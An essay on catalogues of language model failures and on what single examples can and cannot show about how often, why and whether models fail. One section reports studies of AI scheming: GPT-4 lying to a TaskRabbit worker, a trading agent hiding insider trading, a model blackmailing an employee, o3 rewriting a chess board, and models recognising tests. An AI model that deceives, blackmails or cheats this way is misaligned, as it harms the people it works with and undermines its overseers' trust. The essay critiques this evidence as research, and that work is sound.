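# Catalogues of language model failures: what single examples show and what systematic measurement adds

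## What failure catalogues are and the claims drawn from them

A failure catalogue is a collection of individual cases in which a language model went wrong, such as by giving a false date or inventing a court ruling. People usually gather the cases by hand, from their own experiments or from what others post online. Each entry, or instance, is the output one model gave to one prompt at a particular time. Such catalogues multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Readers have drawn broad conclusions from them about how often language models fail, why they fail and whether they are improving. Whether a catalogue can support such a broad conclusion depends on the specific claim.

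A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To answer a prompt, which is the user's question or instruction, the software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It usually picks at random, favoring more probable tokens, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

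Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. In the standard scheme, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that at T = 1 one token has a probability of 80% and the only alternative has 20%. At T = 0.5 the split becomes roughly 94 to 6, and at T = 2 it becomes 67 to 33. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

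In practice, a model at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines (2025) gave an open model from the Qwen3 family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happens because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which varies with the load, can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which sometimes changes which token ranks highest. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. Someone using a public chatbot can't choose those routines,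 and usually can't see the temperature either.

Most catalogued failures are labelled hallucination, bias or capability limitation. A hallucination is a fluent output that states something false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

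Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM reprinted an example that Steven Piantadosi tweeted on 4 December 2022, in which ChatGPT used race and gender to judge who would be a good scientist and favoured white men. One such answer is a reason to suspect bias and look for more examples, but it doesn't show that the difference is systematic.

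A capability limitation is a kind of task that a model cannot do, or cannot do reliably. When Kalai and his co-authors asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. This category overlaps with hallucination. Kalai and his co-authors also present the miscount as an "intrinsic" hallucination, because the answer contradicts the prompt.

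### Two catalogues from early 2023

Within days of ChatGPT's release, more than a million people had tried it, and many posted its failures online. On 2 January 2023, the GitHub user giuven95 began collecting such posts in *Failure archive for ChatGPT and similar models* (2023). This inspired a more formal list, Ali Borji's *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023), which sorted examples "mainly sourced from Twitter" into ten categories, including reasoning, factual errors, mathematics, coding and bias. Later versions have eleven. Borji called the categories arbitrary, which is a reason for caution when comparing the number of entries in each.

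Borji posted the archive on 6 February 2023 and last revised it on 3 April; the GitHub list last changed on 7 April. Both therefore cover little more than the first four months after ChatGPT's release. Borji offered the archive as a remedy for the lack of a comprehensive analysis of ChatGPT's failures, but it is unlikely to be comprehensive because its material came mostly from one social network, where people post what is funny or alarming. Borji also explains why the failures occur, compares ChatGPT with other models and describes it as improving over time.

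The other founding catalogue was a public database that anyone could read or add to. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had tested the earlier model GPT-3 on common sense in 2020. *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things* announced the database in January 2023. Marcus and Davis were impressed by the tests that strangers were inventing and annoyed that the reports were scattered across the internet. They wrote that OpenAI might be tracking errors internally, but that outside scientists had no access to its records. Contributors had to name the model, describe the error briefly, supply a screenshot or the text, and leave an email address for verification.

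Marcus and Davis gave three reasons why models of this kind call for such a corpus. One is that outputs vary. The same question about the first US President's gender had, to their knowledge, drawn correct answers, incorrect answers and odd refusals. (They quote the prompt as "What will be the gender of the first US President?", and a commenter on Marcus's newsletter pointed out that the word "female" had dropped out. With the word restored, the question contains its own answer.)

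Their next reason concerns training data, the text a model learns from. Other researchers had shown that language models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in the training text, such as 24, than with rarer ones, such as 23. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training text, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a correct answer came from a general skill or from a near-copy of the question in the data. Marcus and Davis therefore argued that "no single example can suffice" and that the best one can do is to document general tendencies.

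Finally, people can ask a chatbot almost anything, so no one person will think of every test. Marcus and Davis cited their own experience as evidence. In three years of testing these systems, including on simple arithmetic, they had never thought to check whether the systems could count.

They acknowledged the corpus's weak points. It contains only failures, and they called its list of error types "rough, arbitrary, and incomplete". They vetted examples lightly, preferring to include too many, and did not find every one fully compelling. They also said they wanted to balance press coverage that dwelt on ChatGPT's successes.

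The failures-only rule fits poorly with Marcus and Davis's own argument. If outputs vary at random and the aim is to document tendencies, then the model's correct answers to the same questions are also data. They replied that another website, ShareGPT, already collected conversations of all kinds. But people choose what to post there too, so comparing its successes with the corpus's failures would not give a reliable failure rate. The corpus's strength, which follows from the third reason, is that it gathered a much wider range of tests than two people would have invented.

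The practice has continued beyond the chatbot version that prompted it. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists small studies from October 2016 to July 2025. The earliest examined Google Translate, and the latest tested three recent variants of ChatGPT on 20 handmade mathematics problems. Journalists also keep lists, such as Indicator's *35 notable ai fails from 2025*. A database of court cases involving AI-invented citations had 116 entries when Willison (2025) described it in May 2025.

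In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey published work on reasoning errors, and they maintain a public collection of it. They cite Borji among those who studied failures case by case, and they call the field fragmented. They write that research typically starts with simple tests that expose a glaring failure, then uses larger, systematic evaluations to check how general the failure is. On that description, a catalogue is a starting point for systematic evaluation.

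### Five kinds of claim

Many readers treat a single failure as conclusive. In early 2026, a question circulated on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is a short distance away, should you walk or drive? Many chatbots recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes sceptics who took the replies as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one question.

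The table separates the claims people base on such examples, using a single failure, the invented reference. Its example sentences are illustrations, not findings.

| Kind of claim | Example sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | "ChatGPT can cite a paper that does not exist." | One genuine output, and a check that the paper does not exist |
| This happens because of X | "ChatGPT invents papers because its training rewards plausible wording." | A test that changes X, holds the rest fixed and looks for a change in the failure |
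| This happens in N% of cases | "One in five of ChatGPT's references is fictitious." | A defined set of requests, with the sound references counted as well as the false ones |
| Model A does it more than model B | "GPT-3 invents papers more often than ChatGPT." | The same requests to both models, chosen without regard to how either would do |
| It is getting better or worse | "Chatbots invent fewer papers than they did a year ago." | Comparable requests and the same standard of error at both dates |

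The claim that a failure can happen needs the least evidence, and in its most general form it hardly needs a catalogue. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, observe that a model which gives every string of text some positive probability, as language models commonly do, will hallucinate with positive probability. This follows from the definition, without any testing. A recorded example adds specific information by showing that a particular model made a particular mistake on a question an ordinary person might ask.

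The causes of failures are harder to establish, and the claims about them in the founding catalogues went beyond the evidence. Marcus and Davis wrote that ChatGPT's errors were "inevitable" in a system trained to produce one plausible word after another without engaging with meaning, though they marked this as their opinion.

Kalai and colleagues explain false statements differently. Their mathematical argument applies to any model fitted to the statistics of a body of text, whether or not it predicts the next word. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing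 for "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so guessing still scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A model that always replied "I don't know" would be useless but would never hallucinate, so they do not treat every such error as unavoidable.

Kalai's three wrong birthdays fit both explanations equally well, and three hundred more would not help decide between them. An experiment that changed only the scoring in training might, by showing whether invented birthdays become rarer. It is also an open question where to look for a cause, since Indicator notes that responsibility for an error may lie with the people who wrote the training material, the developers or the users.

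A percentage needs a denominator, the number of cases in which the failure could have occurred, and catalogues don't have one. Marcus and Davis complained that few people realised how "pervasive or broad in scope" the errors were. A corpus can show breadth by including many types of error, but showing how pervasive they are also requires counting the correct answers. The ten trials with DEEPSEEK do have a denominator, though it covers only one question put to one model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment of general-purpose AI, distinguishes evaluations before release, used to estimate how prevalent a problem is, from incident collections afterwards, used to help prevent repeats.

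Comparing models is also difficult because a model with more users will tend to collect more entries whatever its quality. Marcus and Davis could fairly safely say that ChatGPT made "all the same kinds of mistakes" as its predecessors, since a catalogue records kinds of mistakes, but their statement doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them equally often. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* compares models by putting the car wash question to all of them in identical wording, through the software company Opper, with a forced choice between walking and driving. The test was run once per model and then ten times each, because a model that answers correctly half the time can pass or fail a single trial by luck. Opper also put the question to 10,000 people. The result still ranks the models on only one question, which Opper picked because it was already famous as one that models got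 wrong.

Both sides of the argument make claims about change over time. Marcus and Davis were partly responding to a Twitter thread that said, wrongly in their view, that the problems had been fixed. Three years later, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report said in announcing the 2026 edition that hallucinations had become less common. Rerunning old catalogue entries to check such claims can mislead. OpenAI patched ChatGPT soon after Piantadosi's tweet, and ChatGPT then answered the same prompt with an emphatic statement that race and gender are no basis for judging scientists. Anyone who reran that entry would have recorded an improvement, even though Marcus and Davis reported that other users were getting around the patch by wording their requests indirectly.

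## What one example can prove

Suppose a company says that its chatbot never invents court rulings. One invented ruling, once someone has confirmed that no court issued it, is a counterexample, and a single counterexample disproves a claim about every output. The ruling is also an existence proof, because it shows that this chatbot can invent rulings. Both conclusions would hold even if the chatbot's next thousand answers were correct.

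The invented ruling proves very little else. It doesn't show how often the chatbot invents rulings, since a reader could come across one whether that happens in half its answers or one in ten million. Like Kalai's wrong birthdays, it also doesn't show what caused the error. In an example from *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), a software agent fails to find a reward hidden behind an obstacle. The agent may have a poor memory, poor navigation or no grasp that hidden objects still exist.

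A single failure also doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, though this may be the conclusion people most want to draw. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, set off a long argument on this point.

### An ability that appears only sometimes

GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed. The writer Gwern Branwen, who tested it heavily in the summer of 2020, tweeted that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," where sampling means having the model generate answers. A commenter copied the tweet into *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the website MetaFilter. Branwen added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail, some other prompt or setting eventually worked.

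A model is unlikely to answer a hard, open question correctly by accident, so a correct answer is good evidence that it has the knowledge. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge, because the cause can be an ambiguous prompt, too few worked examples or a badly chosen temperature. Branwen compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by luck. Proving that GPT-3 can't do something would require showing that no prompt works, and nobody can try every prompt.

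GPT-3's training makes its wrong answers even harder to interpret. The model was trained to predict text written by people who make mistakes, so predicting well includes predicting their mistakes. For this reason, nost (2021) argues in the unfinished draft *larger language models may disappoint you* that prompting tends to "vastly" underestimate what a model could do.

Ten identical failures at temperature 0 are hardly better evidence of a model's inability than one. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* notes that an unlucky prompt at this setting produces the same wrong answer every time. A tester who drew several answers at a higher temperature, and kept the one that the model scored as most probable, might almost always get the right answer.

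The best-known reply came from Marcus and Davis (2020), whose examples Branwen was disputing. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they gave GPT-3 a story in which you pour yourself some cranberry juice, absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it because you are thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis acknowledged that GPT-3 chose "safe" when a longer prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and offered "dangerous" and "safe" as answers. They were unimpressed because a user has "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work.

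Neither output is strong evidence of what GPT-3 had learned about juice. The first prompt reads like the start of a murder mystery, and nothing in it calls for a realistic outcome. The second offers two choices, so a random guess would have been right half the time.

Branwen and his critics were answering different questions. Branwen asked whether any prompt brings out the ability. That is the right question for someone worried about misuse, since a person who wants instructions for making a poison can try hundreds of wordings and needs only one to work. Marcus and Davis asked whether a user can rely on the answer to whatever wording comes to mind, which matters to someone who wants advice about mixing drinks. A model that shows an ability only sometimes has it in Branwen's sense, but users can't rely on it. Marcus and Davis also concluded that GPT-3 had "only the dimmest sense" of what words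 mean, but a handful of failures can't prove that an ability is absent.

Branwen's rule has a problem too, because a defender can always say that the right prompt exists but hasn't been found. Searching for it also draws on the searcher's own knowledge. As nost points out, a person who keeps rewriting a prompt until it works is testing a human and a machine together, although a prompt that worked on every variation of a task would be convincing.

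A definition of ability that allows for degrees removes some of the difficulty. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Requiring reliable success takes account of Marcus and Davis's complaint, and requiring that the model try takes account of Branwen's, since a model that is continuing a murder mystery isn't trying to give safety advice.

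*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines ability by the probability of success. It separates tasks that a model solves dependably from those it solves by "lucky guesses", and it counts a task as out of reach if 128 attempts all fail. Even then, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Repeated sampling can therefore make it reasonable to conclude that a model can't do one task under one set of conditions, but it can't prove it.

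### The arithmetic of repetition

How likely a tester is to see a failure depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model. Let p be the probability that one run fails. The run then goes well with probability 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the failure rate p is 1%, someone who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing the failure. That chance rises to about 10% with ten runs, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300. Two honest people can therefore form opposite impressions of the same model if one asks a few times and the other asks hundreds of times.

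The formula also applies to successes, which limits Branwen's rule. If a question has two possible answers and the model guesses at random, a tester who tries seven wordings has a 99% chance of getting the right answer at least once. A success found by searching is strong evidence only when the model was very unlikely to produce it by luck. A correct proof or a working program would meet that condition, but the answer "safe" to a question with two possible answers would not.

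Real prompts differ in how likely they are to cause a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the general formula for the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 minus the product of each query's chance of going well. They use it to explain why tests before release miss failures that later turn up in public. A typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used models handle billions a day.

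If a model fails in a particular way once in a million answers, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. But if a billion people each ask the model one question a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. Even if only one in a thousand of those failures reaches social media, a collector will find a new one every day. A second model with the same usage and a failure rate of 1% would fail ten million times a day. A collector who stops at a few hundred entries could fill the catalogue from either model, even though the second fails 10,000 times as often. A long catalogue is therefore almost guaranteed for any popular system, and its length is weak evidence of the failure rate.

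These calculations all assume that the test queries resemble the ones people later ask. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that forecasts of the worst failures can go wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If a model's behaviour on common inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on the rare kind, no forecast based only on common inputs can work. A single catalogue entry can reveal a kind of input that the testers had not thought of and so left out of even a large test.

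### Whether failures or successes teach more

Linguists have had a similar debate over what language models can show about how children learn to speak. Warstadt and Bowman (2022) argue in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* that "positive results from model learners are more meaningful than negative results".

A toy experiment illustrates the reasoning. English speakers can tell that "lives" is right and "live" is wrong at the end of "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives". To find out whether learners need to have met sentences with that many nested clauses, researchers could remove every such sentence from a model's training text and test whether the model still detects the error. If it does, and has no other advantage that a child lacks, children probably don't need those sentences either. If it fails, the cause may be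 something other than the missing sentences, because the model also lacks a child's experience of seeing and handling the things people talk about.

Warstadt and Bowman accept that a failure would also be very informative if the model had every advantage a child has, and more. They prefer evidence from successes because researchers can take advantages away from a model far more easily than they can give it all the advantages of a child.

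Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) took the opposite view in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply to Steven Piantadosi's argument that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. They headed one section "Failures are More Informative than Successes". They object, on practical grounds, that a success counts only if the model couldn't have passed the test without the ability being tested. Their example is BLiMP, a widely used test set that Warstadt helped to create, which checks whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Its items on subject-verb agreement are meant to require a grasp of sentence structure, but a model could get a perfect score on them by making the verb agree with the leftmost noun. In two-thirds of these items the subject is right next to the verb, and in the rest the first noun is always the one the verb must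 agree with.

Their other objection is that two systems can behave identically but work differently, as a digital and an analogue clock may show the same time. A success therefore can't show that a model works as a person does. A failure to behave like a person does show that this model, trained in this way, is a poor model of human thought, though they concede that one failure doesn't rule out neural networks as a class. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues more narrowly, against Warstadt and Bowman, that a success is "inconclusive at best" if there is an unrecognised way to pass the test that humans don't use.

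The objection about shortcuts seems right, and it weakens any argument from a success on BLiMP's agreement items. The objection about clocks mostly concerns a different question. Warstadt and Bowman want to know what a learner doesn't need, while Kodner and his co-authors want to know whether the model is a good theory of the mind. A model that works differently from the mind can be a poor theory of it even if it performs well. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar distinction in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters …*, where he treats Marcus and Davis's examples as evidence about whether human language works like GPT-3, not as predictions about what machines will achieve.

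Most people who read failure catalogues want to know what a model can do. Neither successes nor failures are better evidence of this in general. The strength of either depends on how much effort someone has put into ruling out other explanations, such as luck or shortcuts for a success and a bad prompt for a failure.

### Underclaiming

Failures also go out of date faster than successes. Samuel Bowman, Warstadt's co-author, had already made this point in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), where he uses "underclaiming" for scholarly claims which imply that the best current systems are much less capable than they are.

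Bowman's main example is a famous failure from 2017. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added text to the passages in a reading-comprehension test that fooled the software of the day but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test, and 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet-Base, scored 69 and 77 on the altered versions, cutting the errors by about half. Yet Tal Linzen's award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result in support of a claim about "current deep learning systems", and other papers did much the same. These papers reported the original failure accurately but applied it to systems that Jia and Liang hadn't tested.

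Slow research adds to the problem. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers analysing the kind of language model that was then standard, all from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, got 96%. A reader of these papers could easily have mistaken BERT's limits for the limits of the technology.

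Bowman also warns about test sets that people build by searching for questions a particular model gets wrong. If a model makes any errors at all, someone who searches long enough can assemble a test on which it scores zero. Each question on that test proves that the model can fail, but the score doesn't measure its general ability.

To remedy this, Bowman proposes a rule of thumb that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick it or a model like it. The rule doesn't cover successes. Bowman says this is deliberate, because developers try to preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and get rid of failures. A catalogue of failures therefore usually goes out of date sooner than a catalogue of successes.

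Bowman worries about researchers' credibility, though he does not deny that hype exists or that it does harm. A company that sees a system working well for its own purposes has little reason to believe researchers who say the system understands nothing. The company may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased.

### Anecdotes about AI scheming

Examples can also persuade people that a model is more capable, or more sinister, than the evidence shows. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend.

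Research on ape language began with striking anecdotes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But researchers picked out the most impressive moments and did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and counted the signs. Terrace found the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

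Summerfield and colleagues think some of the best-known evidence for scheming has the same weakness. Their leading example comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who retell the story tend to leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone nudged the model towards the lie.

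In another example, researchers had a model play a stock trader under pressure to improve its results. The model used an insider tip and later hid this from its manager. The researchers themselves described this as a single example and an "existence proof", and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. When Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, reported that a Claude model could recognise tests, it likewise said these observations were less rigorous than its usual work. Summerfield and his co-authors praise such caveats but note that the caveats don't stop others from citing the results as firmer than they are.

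The deeper problem is that a single example can show what a model is able to do (its capability) without showing what it tends to do (its propensity). In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This shows a capability, but it is to be expected of any model that follows instructions. In another, a model playing a company's assistant blackmailed an employee, in a story that the researchers had written to close off other ways of reaching its goal. Counting how often a model does something helps to establish propensity. In games against a strong chess program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board 74% of the time and DeepSeek R1 8% of the time. Summerfield and his co-authors accept the o3 figure as grounds for saying that the model often cheated.

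Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who worked on several of the criticised studies, welcomed the paper and agreed with much of it. He accepted that anecdotes can't show how likely a behaviour is, but defended existence proofs and argued that the need for controls depends on what a study is for. Controls matter a great deal in a study of propensity, because a researcher can get a model to show almost any propensity by asking for it. One demonstration can be enough to show a capability if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. Controls matter least in red-teaming, where people search on purpose for failures in a model's training. One counterexample is enough there, because a red team is trying to refute a claim of the form "the model always follows its specification".

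Hubinger put the blackmail study in this last group, and objected to the suggestion that its authors had "admitted" in the supplementary material that the set-up was artificial, since they had been open about it throughout. Hubinger claimed no expertise but suggested that the early ape research may have been closer to the truth than the comparison implies.

Hubinger's three-way division seems right, and it leaves less disagreement than the tone of the debate suggests. But the TaskRabbit story refutes the claim that "the model never deceives people unprompted" only if the deception was unprompted, and nobody outside OpenAI can check that without the transcript. The blackmail study does refute the claim that the model would never blackmail anyone, at least in a fictional scenario, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary company's assistant would do it.

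### Acting before anyone knows the rate

Sometimes one case is enough to act on. It can often show whether the failure rate could plausibly be low enough to make a precaution wasteful, even without a precise estimate of that rate.

Imagine a pharmacy whose chatbot answers a million questions about doses a year. A pharmacist checks the first 5,000 answers and finds one that recommends ten times the safe dose. Say that each such answer does £100,000 of harm on average, and that switching the feature off would cost £50,000 a year in lost business. Switching it off is then worthwhile if the chatbot makes more than one such error every two years, or one in two million answers. If the true rate were that low, the chance of finding even one error among 5,000 answers would be about 0.25%. The pharmacy should switch the feature off now, and can find out later whether the rate is one in 5,000 or one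 in 50,000. (The sum would not work if someone had picked out the 5,000 answers because they looked wrong.)

The case for acting early gets stronger as the possible harm grows. Jones and colleagues single out high-stakes risks, where "even a single failure can be catastrophic", and Bowman writes that even a small risk of a global catastrophe "warrants a dramatic response". Measuring how often severe failures happen before acting may also be unsafe. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that deliberately causing many of them to study them could be dangerous, even during testing.

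The response to an example should fit what it shows, even when the stakes are high, because high stakes don't make weak evidence stronger. If a chatbot tells someone to walk to the car wash, the person only wastes a short walk, so the developer has time to measure the problem before responding. The blackmail study is a good enough reason for a company to require human approval before an AI assistant emails its staff, because that precaution takes little effort and the harm could be serious. But the study doesn't justify telling the public that AI assistants tend to blackmail people.

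## Choosing the examples and re-running them on later models

GPT-3's story about the fatal cranberry juice was one of six failures that Marcus and Davis printed in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. The article linked to their full set of 157 tests, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), which lists the prompt, GPT-3's answer and their own grade for each. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers, which were nearly correct or just about possible. Critics disputed some of the grades. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests in August 2020. He ran most prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7.

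Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be difficult. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that the game answered reasonably, and kept no record of those prompts. For this reason they called their totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged researchers from using the list to measure progress.

One critic pointed out that the unrecorded successes might outnumber the recorded failures by 100 to one. In that case GPT-3 would have failed about 1% of the time, instead of the 45% in the list. Two people are unlikely to have typed thousands of prompts into a game, but even 200 unrecorded successes would lower the failure rate to about 20%.

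The objection is sound, but the critic could make it only because Marcus and Davis had described how they filtered their examples. They also published the model's successes, which a failure catalogue normally leaves out. Readers therefore know roughly how the selection worked, though not how strong it was.

The article printed only the failed versions, so its readers would not have known from it that GPT-3 had passed two of the six failed prompts at the other temperature setting. One prompt asked how to get a wide dining table through a doorway. GPT-3 failed at temperature 0, where it suggested sawing the door in half, but passed at 0.7, where it suggested taking the table apart. The other prompt was about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. At 0.7, GPT-3 switched to the history of a cremation association, but at 0 it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and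 Davis graded a success.

### The two re-runs of 2022

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander used these failures to argue that the next model fixes each silly mistake of this kind within a year or two. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, he tried the article's six failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and he gave half credit for the sixth, in which a lawyer with stained trousers considers going to court in a bathing suit. GPT-3 answered that this was inappropriate but that the court might excuse it. Alexander also tried nine prompts that Marcus had used against the earlier GPT-2, and counted five to seven correct answers.

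In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) replied by re-running almost the whole list, 80 prompts, on the newer version. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. They agreed that the newer version gave fewer bizarre answers and stuck to the subject better, but the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, which they called a slight improvement.

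They also found a flaw in Alexander's method. He had re-run only prompts that the old version got wrong, so "he could only detect improvement, not deterioration". To detect deterioration, he would also have had to re-run prompts that the old version got right. In one of these, six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that there were now seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

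The frogs were one of several such cases. The 2020 list gives the setting for every test, so a reader can match the 80 prompts with GPT-3's earlier answers at temperature 0. The newer version succeeded on 10 prompts where the old one hadn't, but lost 18 of the old one's successes, so the total fell from 48 to 40. Someone who re-ran only the 32 prompts with failed or flawed answers from the old version would have reported 10 improvements and no losses.

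Davis and Marcus went too far in adding that nobody was measuring such losses. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model! (2021)* had counted the cases that an updated model gets wrong and its predecessor got right. Some appeared even when the "update" was the same model retrained with only the initial random numbers changed. Two models can therefore be about equally good overall and still fail on different questions.

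### Improvement without a better model

Another problem with re-running only failures is regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to look more ordinary when measured again, because the first result was partly due to chance.

Suppose an old and a new model are equally good, each with a 50% chance of answering any of 100 questions correctly. The old model gets about 50 wrong. A tester gives those 50 to the new model, which gets about 25 right. The score on these questions has risen from zero to about 50%, but the new model is no better. It would also fail about 25 of the questions that the old model got right, but the tester never asks those. The old model would show the same apparent improvement if the tester gave it the 50 failed questions again.

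The effect is weaker when luck matters less. Say that both models have a 90% chance on each of 50 easy questions and a 10% chance on each of 50 hard ones. The old model fails about 5 easy questions and 45 hard ones. On those 50, the new model can expect to get 4.5 easy ones and 4.5 hard ones right, or 18%. In general, if p is the chance that either model answers a given question correctly, the expected share of old failures that the new model gets right is roughly

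Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

where Σ means adding up over all the questions. If every p is either 0 or 1, the share is zero and there is no regression to the mean.

Marcus, replying to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, suggested that the success on six questions "may have been a fluke". Whether that is plausible depends on how much luck affected GPT-3's answers. In the first example, a model as good as GPT-3 would have about a 34% chance of correctly answering at least four of six questions that GPT-3 had failed. In the second, the chance would be only about 1%.

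The 2020 tests give some idea of how large the effect was for GPT-3. Summers-Stay ran 75 prompts at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and GPT-3 succeeded on 45 at 0 but only 23 at 0.7. Yet of the 26 prompts that GPT-3 failed at temperature 0, it got four right at 0.7. A tester who re-ran only those 26 would have seen the success rate rise by 15 percentage points, even though the model was the same and the setting was worse.

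Regression to the mean also affected the original list. The critic who raised the unrecorded successes argued that if AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had been identical, all 157 tests would have been failures. That would follow only if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. It didn't, so even an exact copy of the system behind the game would have got some of the prompts right on a second attempt. Some of the 71 successes probably arose this way, though nobody can say how many.

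### Whether GPT-3 had improved

The rise from 45% to 50% is too small to show much by itself. If the tests were independent random draws, the standard error of the change (a measure of how far chance typically moves it) would be

√(0.452 × 0.548 / 157 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rise of 4.8 points, so it runs from about −9 to +18 points. The numbers fit a model that had become noticeably worse as well as one that had become much better.

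The tests weren't independent random draws, though. Marcus and Davis picked the prompts by hand, some were near-copies of others, and most counted twice in 2020 because Summers-Stay ran them at two settings. The two settings are the biggest problem. The 45% for 2020 mixes a success rate of 60% at temperature 0 with one of 31% at 0.7, while Davis and Marcus ran the 2022 tests only at 0.7. Comparing prompt by prompt gives a different result for each setting:

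| 2020 setting | Prompts compared | Successes in 2020 | Successes in 2022 | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 80 | 48 | 40 | 10 | 18 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 74 | 23 | 37 | 19 | 5 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because the temperature is the same in both years. The success rate in that row rose from 31% to 50%, with 19 gains and 5 losses. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 24 changes would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The first row's 10 gains and 18 losses are much weaker evidence of decline, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven almost a fifth of the time.

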